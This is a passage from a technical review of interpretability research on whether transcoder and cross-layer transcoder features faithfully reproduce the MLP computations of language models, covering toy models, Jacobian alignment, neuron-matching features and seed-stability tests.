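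Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They group a neuron's activations by the circuits it takes part in, instead of by how similar the texts look, and find that most neurons have either one such group or one that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

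- A judging model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time against random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the language model undid 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
- The agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

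The detection score has the weakness described above, because random text makes broad descriptions look accurate. It also can't be compared with the 79 to 84 per cent that Paulo and colleagues found for skip transcoders, because their describing model saw 40 examples and ran no experiments, and their test covered the whole range of activations. The simulation result is stronger evidence, since an overly broad description would produce activations in the wrong places and restore less of the model's behaviour. A direct comparison would require the same agents to describe transcoder features from the same model.

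Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of each neuron's range, where Shabalin and Piotrowski also found neurons clearest. Their reason for ignoring the rest is that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the model's experts on every forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. If weak activations matter so little, the neurons' poor scores under quantile sampling matter less too. However, an average over ordinary text could hide rare cases in which weak activations matter a great deal, a concern close to Nanda's about completeness. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

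Shone and Dunlap question whether activating text is the right evidence. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from the text that activates it, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John", but its output only adds "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

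Blind rating, detection and sort evaluations of transcoders all depend on when a feature fires, which its encoder determines. None of them examines the decoder vector, so a feature with a perfect detection score may still add something to the output that its description doesn't mention.

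## Whether the transcoder computes what the MLP computes

A transcoder can have low error and interpretable features and still compute its output differently from the MLP sublayer. This doesn't matter for some purposes, but it does for circuit analysis, because a circuit graph is a claim about which earlier parts of the model causally affected which later ones.

### Two functions that agree on the training text

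Suppose an MLP sublayer reads two input dimensions. The first is 1 when the text is computer code, and the second is 1 when the line is indented. In the training text, all the code is indented and nothing else is, so only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur. The MLP responds to code, but the transcoder has learned to respond to indentation:

| Input | MLP: ReLU(x₁) | Transcoder: ReLU(x₂) |
|---|---|---|
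| (0, 0), ordinary prose | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), indented code | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), code with the indentation signal removed | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), prose with an indentation signal added | 0 | 1 |

On the training text the transcoder makes no error, so swapping it into the model changes no prediction. A reader who labeled its feature "code" would be right about every example. But a circuit graph would trace the feature back to whatever detects indentation, which the MLP does not use. The two functions differ only in the last two rows, where a researcher changes one dimension and leaves the other alone.

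Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the component it replaces. He thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE with clear features and low error is a valid account of what an activation contains, even if it is inconvenient for studying computation. But a transcoder with equally clear features and low error may describe a computation that the model never performs, and the difference may show only on unfamiliar text.

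A single-layer transcoder can differ only so much from the MLP in how it computes, because it has to match the MLP's output after just one nonlinear step. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms sort a list correctly, but if two of them must have the same contents in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. The code example shows that the transcoder's computation can still differ from the MLP's within one step.

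### A feature that memorises one input

Olah built a case in which a transcoder uses that room. His "model" is a layer that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, which two ReLU neurons per entry can do exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input appear again and again, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned an additional feature:

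contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

This feature fires on p and writes p. The transcoder's features for the first three entries rotated so that they no longer fire on p. The output is still right, and the transcoder now needs one active feature for this input instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. But the layer processes p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model did not.

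With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on p and writes (1, 1, 1). If the third entry drops to 0.5, the correct output is (1, 1, 0.5), but the feature's activation falls to 0.5 and it writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The other features would have to make up the difference. Through this feature, a change in one entry changes all three outputs, although in the real layer each entry affects only its own output.

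Memorisation requires both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and its extent in Olah's runs depended on the input's frequency multiplied by the penalty's strength. Repeating p in 5 per cent of the examples was enough. Web text is full of repeated passages such as software licences, so real transcoders probably meet both conditions. However, language models also memorise some of these passages, and a transcoder feature for a passage the model has memorised is accurate. Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, and a toy model can show that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

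### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

In the code example, the two functions give the same output at (1, 1) but respond to different small changes. The Jacobian of a function at a given input is the matrix of these responses. Its entry in row r and column c is the change in output r per unit of change in input c. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the MLP's matrix J and the transcoder's matrix K, treated as two long lists of numbers:

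alignment = Σ J_rc K_rc / (‖J‖ ‖K‖)

At (1, 1) the MLP has the matrix (1, 0) and the transcoder has (0, 1), so the alignment is 0 even though the outputs agree.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of the matrices d_i e_iᵀ over its active features, where d_i is a feature's decoder vector and e_i is its encoder vector. In the small transcoder from the start of this report, only feature 1 is active on the input (2, 1). Its matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), so raising the first input by 1 raises the second output by 3. If the MLP's matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 2), the products of matching entries sum to 6, both matrices have length 3, and the alignment is 6/9, or 0.67.

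For Olah's memorised input, the correct matrix over the first three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The memorising feature's matrix has the same number in all nine places, which gives an alignment of 0.58. Three separate features, one per entry, would give an alignment of 1.

Olah also added the comparison to training, as a penalty on the squared difference between the matrices. For Gemma 3 4B, each matrix would have about 6.6 million entries per token, far too many to compute routinely. Instead, the program can multiply both matrices by the same random vector and penalise the squared difference between the results. This gives the same penalty on average and needs only ordinary backpropagation. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three entries stayed slightly rotated.

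A feature with large weights and a very negative bias has a steep slope but a tiny activation, so it can adjust the Jacobian while adding little to the L1 penalty. A tanh penalty, which is closer to a count of active features, penalizes such features more. Olah also argues that matching the Jacobian perfectly would be wrong if the model uses superposition. When one concept spread over ten neurons is active, he expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones for other things the same neurons help represent, which a good transcoder should leave out.

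### Why cross-layer transcoders may skip steps

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more room to depart from the model, because its features can write to later layers directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the usual training loss rewards it for using that room. Their argument has four premises:

1. A wide, shallow network can often approximate a computation that a deeper network does in several steps.
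2. A CLT contains such a network, since a feature in an early layer can write to the MLP outputs of all later ones.
3. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers costs little or nothing.
4. The loss rewards accuracy and sparsity, and no term in it rewards keeping the intermediate steps.

The third premise depends on the type of CLT. With TopK, extra decoder vectors don't count toward the sparsity limit, which applies only to the number of active features. JumpReLU versions usually weight the sparsity penalty by the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Nine vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total of 9.

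**The toy model.** Lange and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer model by hand, so they knew its true circuit. From four inputs that are each +1 or −1, it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Layer 0 makes the two comparisons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

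On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1. On (1, −1, 1, 1), only e is 1, so i is 0.

They trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in layer 1. Its eight working features, all in layer 0, formed a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final result directly into layer 1's output. A single feature can recognise one input because an encoder vector such as (1, −1, −1, 1) has a dot product of 4 with the matching input and at most 2 with the other fifteen, so with a bias of −3 the feature activates only on that input.

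The difference appears when a researcher sets e, f, g and h to zero before layer 1 reads them. The real model then computes i = ReLU(−1) = 0, but the CLT still outputs 1 for the true inputs because its prediction never depended on those values. Single-layer transcoders trained on the same model learned the correct steps. In layer 1 they read only e, f, g and h, although the original inputs were still available in the residual stream.

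One commenter asked for a test on inputs other than +1 and −1, because an unfaithful circuit matters to him only if it makes wrong predictions in new situations. A simplified table of four features like the one above fails such a test. On (0.5, 0, −1.5, 1.5), the real model gives 1 and the table gives 0.5. Lange welcomed the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The commenter's standard is easier to measure, but Lange's is closer to what people want from a circuit graph when they ask whether a model did the intermediate steps of a calculation or looked up the answer.

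Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of single-layer transcoders on GPT2-small, with 10,000 features per layer and 12 to 15 of them active on average. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the direct contribution to the top prediction came from CLT features in layers 0 and 1, whereas with single-layer transcoders it was spread about evenly over the layers.

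These results fit the argument, but they also fit a CLT that works as intended, because representing each concept only once, in the earliest layer where it appears, would alone shift active features towards the start of the model. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists for ten layers can look the same as a shortcut that skips nine of them.

Lange and colleagues' most specific evidence comes from a single prompt. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The single-layer graph contains features for words related to selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs, which together produce the prediction. The verb features also respond outside licences, firing on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling",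 and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT, whose graph connects the prediction mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers. A reader would therefore conclude from the CLT graph that the recitation is pure memorisation, but from the single-layer graph that general grammar contributes to it.

The steering results make the verb features hard to dismiss, but nobody knows the true circuit for this prompt. A single CLT may also lack a feature because of its width or training, rather than because CLTs have a general incentive to leave it out. Lange and colleagues suggest testing this directly by breaking the connection between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature, and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result.

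They also propose a penalty that adds up the decoder lengths layer by layer, which would remove the discount in the third premise. A commenter who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 informally reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers, which suggests that the discount is not the main cause of the imbalance. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With 80 layers and a window of five, a CLT would need about 400 decoders instead of 3,240.

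Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that in the two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. The correlations were between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the layer and model. They take this as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's computation. This evidence is weak, because a feature that correctly summarised what neurons in several layers compute wouldn't closely resemble a single neuron either.

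### Features that copy neurons

To compare features with neurons in a gated MLP sublayer, Shabalin and Piotrowski first had to give each neuron a single input direction. A gated neuron has two, one for the gate g and one for the second factor u. When g is large and positive, the nonlinear function barely changes it, so the activation is roughly the product g × u, and

g u = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

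A large positive activation therefore requires a large u + g, and a large negative one requires a large u − g. The sum of the neuron's two weight vectors serves as its encoder for positive activations, and their difference serves as its encoder for negative ones. Each neuron becomes two units with opposite write vectors, so the 10,240 neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of the same neuron, with cosine similarities usually above 0.6 or 0.7. Matches this close don't happen by chance. The cutoff separates two groups of features found in most of the 13 transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined: a tight cluster that matches a neuron in both vectors, and a larger group that doesn't. The best cutoff varies from 0.6 to 0.9.

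Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as the rest on average. In the late layers, they make up 5.9 per cent of features and 57.9 per cent of activations in Gemma 3 1B, compared with 37.1 and 82.8 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. Much of the rise is because the larger models have more neurons but transcoders of the same width. Neuron features account for a smaller share of activations in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, that share starts near zero and passes half only around the middle of the model.

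The same division appears in circuit graphs. In the last third of the layers, neuron features make up at least 40 per cent of the nodes for every transcoder except one for Llama 3.2 1B, where the share is about 38 per cent. In the early layers they are never more than a third of the nodes, and their share falls as researchers prune the graph to the most influential nodes.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same text. The neuron's activation predicts whether the feature fires with a median AUC of at least 0.977, so many of these features amount to a neuron with a higher threshold.

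### Which features respond as the MLP does

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment for the sparser Gemma Scope 2 transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. Other layers gave similar results. Keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, which requires no training, matched or beat the transcoder in the late layers.

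With an alignment of 0.3, the transcoder's matrix accounts for only 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian, even with the best scaling. But a matrix built from a few dozen features can't reproduce one built from thousands of neurons, and it shouldn't if Olah is right about superposition. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is more informative than the 0.3 alone, since both groups of features have the same limit.

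One might suspect that this test favours neuron features by design, because the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. A small case suggests otherwise. Suppose two neurons are active, one copying the first input dimension to the first output and the other copying the second to the second. The MLP's matrix then has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Consider three possible features:

| Feature | Encoder | Decoder | Alignment |
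|---|---|---|---|
| Copies one neuron | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Combines both neurons | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| Reads like one neuron, writes like the other | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The feature that combines both neurons matches neither very closely, but it scores as well as the copy. The test should therefore have detected a feature that captured what several neurons compute together. The other features' low scores suggest that most of them are closer to the last row, linking inputs and outputs that occur together in text, as indentation and code did, without following the path through the neurons.

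Large changes to the input also matter. Suppose two neurons together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises to 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0. A transcoder feature that computes 0.5 × ReLU(x) also gives 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so its output is still correct if a researcher removes the input, even though its slope at x = 2 is wrong (0.5 instead of 0). Since circuit experiments usually remove features or change them by a large amount, a feature could fail the Jacobian test and still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the lack of such intervention tests among the limitations of their work.

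### Training the same transcoder twice

If a feature reflects something in the MLP, a second transcoder trained from different random starting values should also learn it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with pairs of TopK transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 active features. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one whose similarity to it was above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder.

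| Width | Shared features | Shared, and a neuron feature | Shared, but not a neuron feature | Activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 13.7% |

At every width except the largest, most shared features are neuron features. At a million features, about 91 per cent of neuron features are shared, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. Making the transcoder 30 times wider only doubles the number of shared features, to roughly the number of units in the MLP.

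Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that greater width is unlikely to uncover many new stable features. However, the number of shared features that match no neuron (fourth column) grows fivefold and shows no sign of levelling off, so wide transcoders do seem to find some reproducible structure beyond the neurons. These features are still a tiny part of a million-feature dictionary, and a researcher would have to train at least two transcoders to identify them.

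A feature can be meaningful even if it fails to recur. Two transcoders might divide the same range of shades into different but equally good sets of colour features. The similarity test would then find few matches, though both sets describe the same shades.

Much of the instability also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that many non-neuron features in a TopK transcoder stay close to their random starting values. As described earlier, neuron features end up with almost no similarity to theirs. Features that stay close to their starting values will differ between seeds, because the starting values differ. The results of the seed test and the initialisation test therefore partly reflect the same fact, and longer training or a different recipe might change both.

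The JumpReLU results support this reading. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one JumpReLU transcoder with encoder vectors of the same initial length as in the TopK runs, most of its live features moved far from their starting values, whether or not they matched a neuron, while the dead features stayed close to theirs. They also report many JumpReLU features that recur between seeds without matching a neuron, but they have not characterised these features.

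### Starting the encoder at the neurons

If features tend to stay near where they start, they could start somewhere more useful than a random direction. Neuron initialisation starts each encoder vector at a randomly chosen input direction of a neuron, for positive or negative activations. With 262,144 features and 20,480 directions, about 13 features start at each direction, and 10 per cent noise keeps these copies from remaining identical. The decoder starts at zero, and training continues as usual.

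At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11 per cent to 92 per cent. For decoders, the share rose from 12 to 93 per cent. The aligned features' share of activations rose from 65 to 95 per cent. The transcoder also reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead features.

The encoder figure is weak evidence of what training discovered, because the encoders started at the neurons and seem to have stayed there. The decoder result had to be learned, but it is expected, because a feature that fires in step with a neuron gets the lowest error by writing what that neuron writes.

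Whether this improves the transcoder depends on what the 13 features at each direction do. If they all fire together, they use extra parameters to copy a neuron that was already available. If each fires on a different use of the neuron, they separate meanings that the neuron mixes while staying close to the real computation. A similarity of 0.5 leaves plenty of room for this, since three quarters of such a vector's squared length lies outside the neuron's direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that a neuron's activations do form clusters, each associated with a small set of neurons firing together. But they concede that their training changes don't make these clusters more common or easier to tell apart than in an ordinary transcoder. So far, there is better evidence that neuron initialisation speeds up training and keeps the transcoder near the MLP than that it helps us learn anything new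 about the MLP.

### Four computations that researchers have traced

**Comparing years.** The "greater-than" circuit makes GPT2-small prefer later years to earlier ones. In the test described earlier, Dunefsky and colleagues found one transcoder feature that harmed performance, apparently by raising the scores of all years. The feature may accurately describe the MLP sublayer, which might raise all years' scores about equally while other parts of its output offset the effect. Or the feature might be a by-product of training that other transcoder features cancel. The total output is the same in both cases. Finding the neurons that write in the feature's direction on these prompts and removing them from the original model could show which explanation is right.

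**Counting characters in a line.** Anthropic researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fire most strongly at particular distances from the start of a line, which together let the model predict when the line is about to break. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B and found eight with a clear peak at layer 20. Seven of them each follow the activation of a single neuron over the length of the line. Most also have weights similar to their neuron's, but at least one has weights that point in a different direction, even though its activation curve has a similar shape with a sharper peak. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee a similar mechanism, even in this simple case.

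Shabalin and Piotrowski report that earlier work by Feucht and colleagues traced base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18's MLP sublayer. These neurons respond periodically as the numbers grow, and they write to a small shared subspace. In three public transcoders, most of the features that write to this subspace are neuron features for those same neurons. Removing the contributions of these neuron features lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, and no other features had a strong effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the less aligned features that write to the same subspace as artefacts of training. The result is persuasive about this circuit, but researchers had already located this computation in neurons, which makes it a favourable place to look for neuron features.

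**The colour red.** The translation of "red" in Gemma 3 4B, described earlier, suggests the opposite, because some transcoder features there combine polysemantic neurons and represent "red" alone. Suppose, for example, that three such neurons each have an input direction that gives 2 on text about red and 3 on text about one other subject, which differs for each neuron. These values sum to 6 on red but only 3 on each of the other subjects, so a feature that reads the sum with a bias of −4 fires only on red. Adding the neurons' write vectors may likewise reinforce what they have in common.

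On text where the transcoder feature is active, the matching neuron's activations form a cluster separate from its activations on other text. This suggests that the feature corresponds to a real division in the neuron's behaviour. The evidence covers only one word in one model, and it doesn't show that later layers use the combination.

### Whether neurons are enough

Two earlier results prompted these comparisons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from MLP neurons were, in some settings, as sparse and faithful as circuits built from learned features. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that thresholded neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. If the transcoder features that behave like the MLP are mostly copies of neurons, it would be simplest to use the neurons directly.

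Cammarata recommends, roughly, that researchers study the network's own parts instead of training a second model that may not use those parts. He also questions whether combinations of neurons carry hidden meaning. In the standard example, an image model seemed to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He says that, on re-examination, nothing in the later layers reads that combination. If that were typical, many non-neuron features would describe patterns the model never uses.

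Others doubt that describing single neurons is enough to explain a model. Hindustan Times, reporting Neel Nanda's worry about completeness, gives a fanciful example in which a neuron for pointed objects might take on a sinister role when it fires together with one for socks. Correct descriptions of both neurons would not reveal that role. The colour red is a harmless example of the same kind, and so are the two-word phrases that have dedicated transcoder features but almost never have dedicated neurons.

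The case for neurons is strongest in the late layers of dense models, where neuron features dominate. In early layers, most of the transcoder's activity matches no single neuron, so either the transcoder adds structure that the MLP lacks or the neurons work in groups. The lower KL of corrected neurons is also evidence for neurons, though, as noted earlier, only the neurons' correction was trained on KL.

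The results of the three tests also come from different transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured Jacobian alignment only for JumpReLU transcoders. The seed table and the features that stay near their starting values come from TopK transcoders, and JumpReLU behaves differently on the initialisation test and perhaps on the seed test. No single transcoder in their study shows all three weaknesses. Because they used only two training pipelines, it is hard to tell which results hold for transcoders in general and which depend on a learning rate or a starting scale. Their main comparisons cover base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, use mostly English text, and include only strong activations of single tokens.

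The findings justify checking each important transcoder feature instead of trusting or rejecting the whole dictionary. A feature has support that low reconstruction error can't provide if it matches a neuron, recurs in a second training run or changes the original model's behaviour as predicted. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend focusing on features that recur and align with the original module. They also suggest that SAEs on the MLP's output may be a better basis for circuit graphs, because they learn fewer neuron features and need fewer resources.

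How faithful a transcoder must be depends on what it is used for. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year its priorities have "shifted substantially" towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. This is partly because of the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and the concern that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A full decomposition needs nearly every feature to be faithful. Someone investigating a single incident can use a transcoder to form a hypothesis about what the model was doing, then test it on the original model. An unfaithful feature would then waste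 time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion.
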